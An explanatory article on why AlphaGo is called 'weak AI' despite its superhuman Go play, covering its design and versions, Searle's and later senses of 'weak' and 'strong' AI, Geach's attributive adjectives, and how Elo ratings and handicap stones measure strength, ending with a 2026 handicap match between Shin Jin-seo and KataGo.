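# Why AlphaGo is called weak AI although it plays Go better than people: defining AI levels relative to a domain

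## What AlphaGo was and why its label puzzles people

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. It was built by DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google. Between 2015 and 2017, successive versions beat the European champion Fan Hui, then Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles, and then Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world at the time. The final version learned the game without any human examples. Silver and Hassabis (2017) called it "arguably the strongest Go player in history" in *AlphaGo Zero*.

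AlphaGo plays Go better than people, yet writers on AI use it as a stock example of "weak" or "narrow" AI. People who know the field usually accept both descriptions, but a newcomer will reasonably suspect that one is wrong. In this use, "weak" refers to how little else the program can do (an older, philosophical use concerns whether a computer could have a mind). Go players use "weak" to mean bad at Go, and so do the engineers who built AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the first paper on the program, credits one early method with "weak amateur level play in Go".

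### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays in place unless the opponent captures it by occupying every empty point next to the group it belongs to. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other. Under Chinese rules, which DeepMind used for its matches, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points those stones surround. The game ends when both players pass or when one resigns. All five games between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol ended in resignation.

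Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points, called *komi*, as compensation. In AlphaGo's matches the komi was 7.5, and the half point rules out a draw.

Beginners hold kyu grades, good amateurs hold dan grades, and professionals have a separate dan scale that runs from 1 to 9. Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional when he played AlphaGo, and Lee Sedol was a 9-dan. When players of unequal strength want a close game, the weaker one takes Black and puts several *handicap stones* on the board before White's first move. The number of stones needed roughly measures the gap between the players. Numerical ratings, estimated from game results, measure it more precisely.

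Go involves no dice or hidden cards, so in principle a computer could find the best move in any position by tracing every possible continuation to the end. In practice, there are far too many continuations to trace. Silver and colleagues estimate that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, against roughly 35 and 80 for chess, which gives roughly 10^360 possible sequences for Go and 10^123 for chess. Chess programs got around this problem by looking a limited number of moves ahead and scoring the resulting position with a formula. Nobody had found a formula that worked well enough for Go, and the best programs before AlphaGo played at the level of strong amateurs.

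### How it chose a move

The 2015 version combined two neural networks with a search procedure. (A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure tunes on examples.)

1. **Proposing moves.** The *policy network* takes a board position as input and gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server, so that it gave high probability to the moves those players had made. On positions it had not met in training, it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4%.

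2. **Learning from self-play.** DeepMind then had a copy of the policy network play more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it towards the moves that led to wins. The new copy beat the original in over 80% of their games.

3. **Estimating who is winning.** The *value network* takes a position and predicts the winner. Its training data came from another 30 million games of self-play, with a single position from each. A first attempt had used whole human games and failed in an instructive way: neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the results of particular games and did about twice as badly on new ones, measured by mean squared error.

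4. **Searching.** During a game AlphaGo built a tree of possible continuations through many simulations. At each position in the tree a simulation follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N the number of times the search has already tried it. Moves that look plausible therefore get an early trial, and the bonus shrinks as evidence about them builds up. On reaching a new position the program evaluated it in two ways, with the value network and with a very fast, crude playout to the end of the game, and gave the two equal weight. When its time was up, it played the move that the simulations had visited most.

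The policy network reduces the number of moves to consider, and the value network reduces how far ahead the program must look. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, did against Garry Kasparov. Surprisingly, the complete program played better with the policy network from the first step, which imitated humans, than with the one from the second step, even though the second was the better Go player on its own. Silver and colleagues guessed that humans choose from a wider spread of promising moves, which gives the search more good options to explore.

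The last version, AlphaGo Zero, did not learn from human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described a single network that both suggested moves and predicted the winner, starting from random play. Search guided by the network usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so they trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. They then ran a new search with the improved network and repeated the process. Within three days, the program had played 4.9 million games against itself. It discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and came to prefer some previously unknown variations. It mastered "ladders", a capturing sequence that human players learn in their first lessons, only late in training.

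### One name for several programs

Different versions of AlphaGo, with different training and hardware, played the matches that made it famous. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues gave the versions separate names, and named two of them, AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, after the players those versions had beaten. The hardware column counts graphics processors (GPUs) and TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks.

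| Version | Date | Opponent | Result | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 | 176 GPUs, many machines |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 48 TPUs, many machines |
| AlphaGo Master | Around New Year 2017 | Leading professionals, online | 60–0 | 4 TPUs, one machine |
| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | Ke Jie | 3–0 | 4 TPUs, one machine |
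| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 2017 | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 | 4 TPUs, one machine |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days' training | 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 | 4 TPUs, one machine |

Even the two rows for AlphaGo Zero describe separate training runs, the second with a larger network. So the name "AlphaGo" covers programs so different in strength that one lost 100 games out of 100 to another.

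How good AlphaGo was depends on the version. Silver and colleagues wrote in January 2016 that their program played at the level of the strongest humans. Lee Sedol, judging from its games against Fan Hui, thought it had reached top amateur level but not yet professional level. Lee lost to AlphaGo in March 2016, but he played a later version with larger networks and more training, so his defeat doesn't settle who was right about the version that played Fan Hui in October 2015.

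### What no version could do

None of these programs could play chess. The input to AlphaGo's networks was a stack of 19 by 19 grids that recorded facts about Go stones, and the output was a set of probabilities for Go moves and an estimate of who would win, so the networks could not represent chess positions or moves. For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues gave a short list of the built-in knowledge that an engineer would have to replace before the program could learn another game of the same kind: the rules, the scoring, the shape of the board and its symmetries under rotation and reflection. DeepMind soon built a successor, AlphaZero, that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but the earlier programs could not play chess unless engineers rebuilt them.

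No version of AlphaGo could hold a conversation or explain a move. The closest it came to an explanation was its search record, which showed how often it had tried each move, how well each had done and what continuation it predicted. An expert can learn something from such a record. In his commentary on an informal game against AlphaGo, Fan Hui said he preferred the reply the program had predicted to the one he had played. People had to put the reasons for AlphaGo's moves into words themselves, which could take a while. The best-known example is move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalled that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

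A child who learned Go last week can talk about the game, give some sort of reason for a move and start on chess this afternoon. The same child would lose to every program in the table. Any vocabulary for AI levels has to leave room for both facts, and for that three terms are useful:

- A **domain** is a bounded set of tasks within which one judges performance, such as Go on a 19 by 19 board under fixed rules.
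- **Performance** is how well a system does a given task, usually in comparison with people or other programs.
- **Generality** is how wide a range of tasks a system does at a stated level of performance.

These terms mostly resolve the apparent contradiction. "Weak AI" commonly describes a system's lack of generality, so AlphaGo can be weak AI and still be "the strongest Go player", which describes its performance in one domain. Hassabis makes a similar distinction when he calls DeepMind's later scientific models impressive but "highly specialized" and contrasts them with the general systems he thinks the largest scientific problems will need.

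### What a claim about level leaves open

Suppose somebody says that AlphaGo is "superhuman" and makes clear that they are talking about performance only. Four things still need filling in.

One difficulty is defining the domain, because "Go" is less precise than it sounds. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's value network for a komi of exactly 7.5. When they let other programs start with handicap stones, they kept this komi, contrary to the usual practice, because the network had not been trained for any other. For a human player, Go with a different komi is still Go, and adjusting to it isn't much trouble. We would have to test whether it counts as the same domain for the program.

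Whether the word "strong" fits a program also depends on the *comparison class*, the group against which one judges it. Running on a single machine, the 2015 version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against the other Go programs of its time. It still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial programs, when Crazy Stone received four handicap stones. Against professional players, the evidence in 2015 was one match with one 2-dan, and any version from that period would look feeble against AlphaGo Zero.

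A description of AlphaGo's level also needs to state the standard of success. In October 2015, Fan Hui played AlphaGo in five formal games, with an hour each on the clock, and five informal games, with only 30-second periods for each move. He lost the formal games 5–0 and the informal ones 3–2. The two sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match, but someone interested in fast Go would report a much closer contest. Margins of victory can also make a contest look closer than it was. Ke Jie lost his first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but this doesn't show that he nearly matched the program. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to win, with no reward for winning by more, so a half-point win counted as much as a large one.

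Finally, a claim about level needs a *system boundary*, a decision about which parts count as the system being judged. In 2015, AlphaGo running on many machines won 77% of its games against the same program running on one. Search matters far more than the number of machines. When Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero's network pick its moves without searching ahead, it rated slightly below the version that beat Fan Hui. With search, the same network rated above every other version of AlphaGo.

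## What "weak" and "strong" mean in artificial intelligence

The American philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" in 1980 to name two views about the mind rather than to rate programs. Later writers used the terms to describe how broad a system's abilities are, which is why AlphaGo is called weak AI.

### Searle's sense: claims about minds

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) asked what computer simulations of human thinking can teach us about the mind. According to weak AI, a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. According to strong AI in Searle's sense, a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things, and the program also explains how people do the same task.

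In Searle's sense, weak AI and strong AI are positions that people hold or reject, so strictly speaking no program can be either one. Searle also called weak AI "cautious" AI, a word that suits a position better than a machine. He had no objection to weak AI, at least in that paper, and aimed his argument at strong AI.

Two psychologists could agree about the result of every game AlphaGo played and still disagree about strong AI, or at least about whether AlphaGo has the right sort of program. One might think the program is a useful source of ideas about how people choose moves. The other might think that it understands Go, and that its networks and search explain how Lee Sedol understands it. They couldn't resolve this disagreement by studying the game records.

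Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. He was targeting a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat it, although this isn't stated in the story.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, and he can follow them by looking only at the symbols' shapes. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Suppose the rules are so good that people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, and that he also answers questions about stories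 in his native English equally well. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

On Searle's view, better answers can't turn weak AI into strong AI, because the answers in the example are already perfect. He granted that understanding comes in degrees, and said he understood stories best in English, less well in French, and still less well in German. But he said the computer's understanding "is zero", not partial like his understanding of German.

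Many philosophers reject the argument. One reply is that the man is part of a larger system, including the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Aalto University's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* notes that others argue we should credit a system with understanding if it behaves exactly like one that understands. On that view, good enough performance would settle the question, but the task would have to be something like open-ended conversation.

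A better result at a board game gives little support to either side. Searle accused the inventor Ray Kurzweil of citing Deep Blue's chess as evidence that computers have superior intelligence. Kurzweil objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he had mentioned Deep Blue to show how differently people and machines approach chess.

### How "strong" came to mean general

Searle had used "strong AI" as the name of a thesis, but by 2005 Kurzweil was using it for a kind of machine that somebody might build. Treder (2005), in *Advanced Human Intelligence*, quoted a *Forbes* essay in which Kurzweil described strong AI as machine intelligence with "the full range of human intelligence". He contrasted it with "narrow" AI, which "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks", such as routing e-mail, diagnosing heart disease and landing aircraft. Neither definition mentions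 understanding. Kurzweil also estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, and predicted that this much computing power would cost $1,000 by around 2020.

In that essay, Kurzweil contrasted "strong" AI with "narrow" rather than "weak" AI. His definition of narrow AI also required a program to do its task well, so AlphaGo clearly qualifies but a program that plays Go badly does not. Other definitions omit this condition. A Santa Fe Institute course describes narrow AI as the ability to solve one "very discrete task", with no expectation that the system can solve similar ones, and also calls it "applied AI".

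Leaving performance out of the definition is more useful because it separates how many tasks a system can do from how well it does them. **Narrow AI** is then a system that is competent in only one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. It is usually contrasted with **artificial general intelligence** (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions of AGI differ on which tasks and which people.

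"Weak" and "strong" originally referred to a claim about minds, but came to describe a machine's range of abilities. Tim Tyler, in an undated essay on his own website, attributes the change to people who overheard experts discussing the "strong AI hypothesis" and didn't really understand it. In his account, they gathered that supporters of machine intelligence were calling the machines strong and sceptics were calling them weak, and concluded that the words described what the machines could do. This is plausible, but Tyler offers no evidence for it, and he calls Searle's distinction "idiotic".

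People who knew Searle's paper also shifted from one use of the terms to another, so misheard conversations may not be needed to explain the change. Searle's own abstract described strong AI as an attempt to create intentionality artificially, which makes it a project rather than a claim. (Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a thought can be about Paris.) A course from The Open University quotes Searle's definition of strong AI and, a few lines later, describes most of its own "strategies and techniques" as weak AI. Once "weak AI" names a kind of technique, people can easily start calling any program built that way a weak AI.

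People also tend to imagine a general AI as having a mind. The Santa Fe Institute notes that some researchers think a general AI might be conscious. Aalto University gives the example of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which reasons and makes decisions as people do and seems to have emotions. People who expect the first general machine to also be the first with a mind can use one word for both.

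Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines the terms differently again. Its weak AI hypothesis is that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and its strong AI hypothesis is that machines that did so would really be thinking. Russell and Norvig remark that most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and don't care about the strong one. Both are still claims, as in Searle's paper, but Searle's weak AI was about what computers can contribute to the study of the mind, while Russell and Norvig's is about how machines can behave, across any range of tasks. A machine that did every job on Earth without thinking would therefore fit their weak hypothesis, even though it would be a clear case of strong AI in the breadth sense.

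"Weak" and "strong" now very commonly refer to the breadth of a system's abilities. Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* gives "strong AI" as another name for AGI, and the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab has a glossary entry titled *Weak AI (Narrow AI)*. Aalto University calls this usage loose and warns students that Searle's strong AI has nothing to do with how many tasks a system can perform.

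### Playing strength, and why the three meanings are independent

When Go players call someone strong, they mean **playing strength**, which is how reliably a player wins at a game against a stated set of opponents. It doesn't depend on how the player finds moves or whether the player can do anything else. Because it is relative to the opponents, the same person can be strong among amateurs and weak against a professional.

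AlphaGo and two imaginary systems show how the three meanings come apart.

| System | Searle's sense: does it have a mind? | Breadth sense | Playing strength at Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No, if Searle is right | Narrow, so "weak" | Very strong |
| A conscious program that plays only Go, and plays like a beginner | Yes, by assumption | Narrow, so "weak" | Weak |
| A general system without a mind that plays like an average club member | No, by assumption | General, so "strong" | Middling |

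The imaginary systems could play Go at any strength. Their entries under mind and breadth would not change if the conscious program became world champion or the general system learned to beat AlphaGo.

The column about minds simplifies Searle a little, since his terms apply to claims. He thought that brains are machines that think, but he denied that running a program is ever enough for thinking. A conscious Go machine would therefore confirm strong AI only if its program alone made it conscious. If its consciousness depended on special brain-like hardware, Searle could accept it without changing his mind. His 1980 paper dealt mainly with understanding, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a shift in his work towards consciousness and intentionality, so a conscious player is a fair test case.

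Some philosophers would object to the last row. If having a mind is only a matter of behaving the right way, then any system that behaves like a person in every respect has a mind, and a fully general system without one is impossible. This would link the mind and breadth columns for very general systems, but it wouldn't link either column to playing strength or imply that AlphaGo has a mind.

### Why "AlphaGo is a strong AI" doesn't follow

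The confusion over AlphaGo often takes the form of a short argument:

1. AlphaGo is strong.
2. AlphaGo is an AI.
3. So AlphaGo is a strong AI.

Both premises seem true, and the argument's form seems valid. For example, if the thing on the table is red and it's a book, then it's a red book.

The statement "AlphaGo is strong" is incomplete. The evidence for it is game results, so it can only mean that AlphaGo is strong at Go, and even that depends on the version and the opponents.

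AlphaGo is an AI in the sense that it is an AI program. In Searle's usage, however, "strong AI" names a thesis about programs. The conclusion that AlphaGo is a strong AI makes no sense on that reading, because a program isn't a thesis. The nearest sensible claim is that AlphaGo has a mind, which the premises don't support. If "strong" refers to breadth, the conclusion means that AlphaGo is general, which is false. The conclusion follows only if "strong" keeps its original meaning, and then it means only that AlphaGo is an AI program that plays Go well.

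A newcomer who finds the label "weak AI" absurd makes the same inference in the opposite direction. They reason that because AlphaGo is weak AI and plays Go, it must be a weak Go player.

Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, described a family of adjectives that break arguments of this kind. Peter Geach was a British philosopher whose real subject was moral language, but he started with fleas and elephants. *Geach Is Right, but God Is Good*, a paper on his argument, quotes his definition. Take a phrase of the form "an A B", such as "a red book". The adjective is *predicative* if "is an A B" splits up logically into "is a B" and "is A". Otherwise it is *attributive*. "Red" is predicative, because a red book is a book and is red. "Big" is attributive, and we can see why by pretending that it isn't:

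1. This is a big flea.
2. So it is a flea, and it is big.
3. Every flea is an animal.
4. So it is an animal, and it is big, which makes it a big animal.

The mistake is in step 2, which separates "big" from the noun it depended on. *What Is an Attributive Adjective?* rightly objects that Geach never explained what "splits up logically" means, so readers have to work it out from the arguments he wanted to block. Judged by those arguments, "strong" is attributive, at least when it describes a player. AlphaGo is a strong Go player, but concluding from this that it is a strong AI repeats the mistake in step 2, because it moves "strong" from "Go player" to "AI".

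Geach's main thesis was that "good" and "bad" are always attributive. His reasoning also applies easily to "strong" and "weak", since a strong player is more or less a good one.

### Several meanings, or one meaning and a comparison class?

So far there are two explanations of what goes wrong in the argument about AlphaGo. One is that "strong" has several meanings, and the argument switches between them. The other, Geach's, is that "strong" has a single meaning, which needs a noun or a comparison class to complete it. The flea example doesn't quite explain AlphaGo, although people often present it as a complete explanation.

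Linguists call adjectives like "big" and "strong" *gradable*, because things can be more or less big or strong. On a common analysis, "x is strong" is true when

m(x) > s(C).

Here m is whatever the speaker is measuring, C is the comparison class, and s(C) is the standard for that class. In the flea argument, m is size throughout. When the comparison class changes from fleas to animals, the standard becomes much higher, and the flea no longer meets it.

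Suppose we still measure strength at Go but compare AlphaGo with other AI programs instead of Go players. The standard drops, because most AI programs can't play Go at all, so AlphaGo stands out even more than it does among Go players. Changing the comparison class therefore can't explain by itself why AlphaGo is called weak AI. The measure must also have changed, from how well a program plays Go to how many kinds of task it can do.

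The "weak" in "weak AI" is relative to human beings, although the phrase doesn't mention them. A "strong amateur", by contrast, is strong *for an amateur*. Hardly anybody who calls AlphaGo weak AI believes that it is weak for an AI. Even its breadth was ordinary, since nearly all AI programs in 2016 did one kind of thing.

In a better version of the single-meaning explanation, the noun can determine what is measured as well as how much of it is enough. A good knife cuts well and a good Go player wins, yet "good" doesn't seem to be ambiguous. Perhaps "strong AI" just means strong *as an intelligence*, and the right measure of an intelligence is its range. AlphaGo would then be strong as a player and weak as an intelligence, and "strong" would have the same meaning in both cases. This may be why using "strong" to mean broad sounded natural enough to catch on.

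This works less well for "AI", which doesn't name a single purpose the way "knife" does. DeepMind built AlphaGo to win at Go, and by that standard it's an excellent AI. Searle's sense of "strong AI" doesn't fit the scheme either, because he argued that no level of performance would give a program a mind.

AlphaGo's label is puzzling mainly because "weak" has several meanings. Comparison classes answer a separate question, which is how the version that beat Fan Hui could be strong for a program and still, in Lee Sedol's opinion, weak for a professional. The noun doesn't always determine the comparison class. "She's a strong player" implies more skill at a professional tournament than at a school Go club.

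### Where the labels collide

In *Keep the Future Human*, which argues against building AGI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) uses "weak" in two senses. His table of AI types lists "weak AI" as a related term for narrow AI, with chess programs among the examples. It also lists "AGI [weak]" as a related term for general-purpose AI that performs tasks at an average human level, with the language models o1 and Claude 3.5 as examples. The higher levels are "AGI [partial]", at expert level in most tasks, and "AGI [full]", at or beyond expert level in roughly all of them.

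"Weak" has two meanings in this table. A "weak AI" system lacks generality, however well it performs. An "AGI [weak]" system has generality, but its performance is modest compared with an expert's. AlphaGo is weak only in the first sense, and Claude 3.5 only in the second.

Aguirre was almost certainly aware of the underlying problem. He rejects the idea of a single "human level" because people differ greatly in their abilities and a machine can be far above people in one ability and far below them in another. He also describes his categories as points along continuous spectra. The apparent contradiction in calling AlphaGo "weak" comes from the vocabulary he inherited.

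The forecasting website Metaculus uses a similar label. It asks when the first "weakly general AI" will arrive, and it has a separate question with a more demanding definition. Aguirre refers to the two as predictions for "weak" and "full" AGI. In ordinary English, "weakly general" describes something that only just counts as general. But if "weak" means narrow, a weak general AI is a narrow general AI, which is a contradiction.

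"Strong narrow AI" describes AlphaGo well if "strong" refers to performance. If "strong" refers to breadth, the phrase means "general narrow AI", which is a contradiction. Aguirre's phrase for such systems, "superhuman narrow AI", avoids this because readers won't take "superhuman" to mean "general", though the word raises other difficulties.

### Is "weak AI" a harmless name?

A defender of the label can reply that an established term doesn't have to mean what its words suggest. White wine is yellow, for example, and physics students learn what the weak force is from the theory rather than from its name. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab defines weak AI in its glossary as AI for specific tasks and immediately adds that such systems often surpass people at them. A reader who understands that definition won't conclude that AlphaGo plays badly.

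This defence is correct for texts that define "weak AI" and use it consistently. The term need not cause mistakes in their arguments, and a reader who treats it as a single unit, like "white wine", understands it correctly.

But a fixed term works best when readers won't take its words in their ordinary sense. "White wine" causes no confusion because nobody sells wine the colour of milk. People do call a Go program weak when it plays badly, and they do so in the same discussions where they call AlphaGo weak AI. "Weak AI" also has two technical meanings. Searle's is still used in philosophy and teaching, which is why Aalto University has to explain both. Without a definition, a reader has to choose between these two meanings and the everyday one.

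A "strong AI" can also be worse at a particular task than a "weak AI", although the adjectives suggest the opposite. The general system in the table of imaginary systems is "strong AI", but it plays Go like an average club member and would lose nearly every game to AlphaGo, which is "weak AI".

"Narrow" makes the same distinction and is less likely to mislead, because it plainly refers to range. "A narrow AI that plays Go better than any professional" sounds like an ordinary description, but replacing "narrow" with "weak" makes it puzzling. "Narrow" is still an imperfect replacement, since it doesn't specify how narrow a system is, and Kurzweil's version also included a level of performance.

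Tyler would rather drop "strong AI" and call an AI "intelligent", "smart" or "powerful" instead. These words avoid the clash with Searle's use of the term, but they don't separate breadth from performance. Calling AlphaGo a powerful AI, for example, doesn't specify what it is powerful at or compared with whom.

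## How strength at Go is measured

Go players measure strength numerically in several ways. The best known is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players and DeepMind used to compare the versions of AlphaGo.

### Elo ratings

An **Elo rating** is a number estimated from game results, such that the difference between two ratings predicts the share of games each player wins. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

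1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and a draw, in games that allow one, as a half. Players with equal ratings each expect to score 50%, while a player rated 200 points higher than the opponent expects 76%, and one rated 400 points higher expects 91%. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating of 5,185 means nothing until we know the other players' ratings. Silver and colleagues gave these ratings in the AlphaGo Zero paper, and the last two columns follow from the formula.

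| Player | Rating | Points below AlphaGo Zero | Games AlphaGo Zero should lose to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days' training) | 5,185 | – | – |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 327 | 1 in 8 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 1,446 | 1 in 4,100 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 2,041 | 1 in 127,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 | 2,130 | 1 in 211,000 |

(The formula printed in their paper has e where this one has 10. That would make a 200-point lead worth only 62%, but the paper gives 75% for the same lead, so they must have meant 10.)

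AlphaGo Zero's rating was 327 points higher than AlphaGo Master's, so it was predicted to win about 87% of their games, and it won 89 out of 100. Luck alone would typically shift such a result by three or four games, so the prediction was about as accurate as it could be. It held even though the ratings came from games at five seconds a move and the match games gave each program two hours.

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is only weak evidence that ratings predict results. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 gives it a lead of 1,446 points, which predicts a score of 99.98% and makes a clean sweep of 100 games almost certain. But that rating belongs to a larger version that trained for 40 days, and the version that won 100–0 had trained for three. The score also gives little information about the size of the gap. A player with a lead of 600 points would win all 100 games about 4% of the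 time, so the true gap was probably larger than that, but we can't tell from the result whether it was 1,000 points or 3,000.

### What a rating depends on

The formula rates all players on a single scale. If A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 above C, then A is 400 above C and should score 91% against C, even if A and C have never played each other.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) used this kind of reasoning to decide when programs became better than people. AlphaGo Master's 3–0 win over Ke Jie wasn't enough, since an equal player would win three games in a row one time in eight. But AlphaGo Zero later beat Master in 89% of their games. So if Master could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, Grace argued, AlphaGo Zero would win more than half. The Elo formula gives the same 11% threshold, because at that point the two rating gaps are equal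 and cancel out. The argument is convincing because the threshold is so low, but it assumes that beating Master and beating Ke Jie take the same skill. If a program beats champions but loses to a much weaker player who uses a special trick, a single rating can't properly describe its strength.

Ratings also depend on which players are in the pool. DeepMind's programs learned largely by playing themselves, and Silver and colleagues warned that ratings based on the programs' games with each other would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". This is probably because a program trained against its own earlier versions becomes especially good at beating that kind of opponent. To correct for the bias, the researchers added the results of AlphaGo Fan's match with Fan Hui and AlphaGo Lee's match with Lee Sedol. They also fixed the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and three older programs at previously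 published values. The link between DeepMind's scale and human players therefore depends on a handful of games against only two people.

Some popular comparisons of AlphaGo's rating with human ratings are doubtful. World Economic Forum (2017) put Ke Jie at about 3,700 and AlphaGo Zero at almost 5,200, and called the difference far bigger than the gap in chess between Magnus Carlsen, at about 2,800, and the best programs, at about 3,400. The blog post *Truth from Zero* (2017) also treated a lead of over 1,500 points as a measure of the achievement. If both ratings were on the same scale, such a lead would mean that the best human would win about one game in 5,000. But a professional's rating comes mostly from games against other professionals, while AlphaGo Zero's comes from a tournament inside DeepMind. Nobody has played the thousands of games needed to show whether the two scales match.

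The gap in Go is also hard to compare with the gap in chess because strong chess players often draw. *Truth from Zero* reports that AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program, won 28 games against the chess program Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 100 rating points. Go with a komi of 7.5 has no draws, so a comparable superiority could produce a much larger lead.

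A program's rating also depends on its hardware and how much time it has. In the table, five seconds of search adds 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. Every program in that tournament had five seconds, but they ran on very different hardware, so they didn't have equal computing power.

### Why the winning margin misleads

The margin of victory can't replace hundreds of games as a measure of AlphaGo's strength, because the program chooses the move most likely to win, even if it would win by fewer points. Given one move that wins by 20 points nine times out of ten and another that wins by half a point 19 times out of 20, AlphaGo would choose the second. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) reported that Hassabis explained the half-point win over Ke Jie in the same way, saying that the program takes "the most certain path to victory,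 with less risk".

The same habit makes positions hard to judge during a game. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) suggested that Lee Sedol's early games had looked balanced to professional commentators while his chances were steadily shrinking. He thought AlphaGo might have won even if Lee had started with an extra stone. After AlphaGo played some strange moves and lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note saying that this partly invalidated what he had written. A game that looks even may hide AlphaGo's strength or may really be fairly even, and we can't tell which from the score.

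### Handicap stones

A handicap makes the stronger player start from behind, so AlphaGo can't coast on a lead. We measure the gap in strength between two players by the number of handicap stones at which they win equally often.

David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, gave figures for the gaps in strength between its versions at a conference during the Ke Jie match. According to Andy Okun's report for the American Go Association, AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to the best earlier programs, such as Zen and Crazy Stone. AlphaGo Lee could give three to AlphaGo Fan, and AlphaGo Master could give three to AlphaGo Lee.

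These figures suggest that a handicap stone does not correspond to a fixed number of Elo points. The three stones between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee correspond to 595 points, or about 200 per stone. The three between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master correspond to 1,119, or about 370 per stone. In a chart from DeepMind (2017), Crazy Stone has a rating of roughly 1,900, so the four stones between it and AlphaGo Fan correspond to about 310 points each. Rounding to whole stones may explain some of this variation, but the same three-stone difference clearly corresponded to two very different gaps in results.

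Silver also warned that a human would not necessarily need the same number of handicap stones as a weaker version of AlphaGo. According to professionals at the event, whose explanation Okun passed on, AlphaGo plays slackly when it is ahead, so a version that receives three stones may let its opponent catch up. A careful human would keep more of the advantage and might need fewer stones for an even game.

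Go programs used to receive a handicap when they played professionals, but now the professionals receive it. In 2013, Crazy Stone received four stones and beat Yoshio Ishida, a 9-dan professional. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, received two stones in a three-game match in Seoul against KataGo, an open-source program that commentators generally regard as the strongest available.

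Shin himself chose the two-stone handicap, which was worth about 18 points at the start. He said that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and that three stones would have given him the advantage (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*, Shin had five hours plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards.

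| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July 2026 | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July 2026 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July 2026 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

The result surprised most people who follow the game. Seoul Shinmun's *역시 ‘신공지능’! 최강 바둑 인공지능 꺾었다* (2026) reported that KataGo had repeatedly beaten professionals with two handicap stones in practice games, and that at least one professional had lost with four. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that some analysts thought a top player might need six. Shin's wins are evidence against that estimate, at least for Shin with five hours to think.

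Three games are too few to show that two stones is the right handicap. A player with only a 30% chance of winning each game would still win at least two of the three about 22% of the time. Shin told reporters that he couldn't say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo at this handicap.

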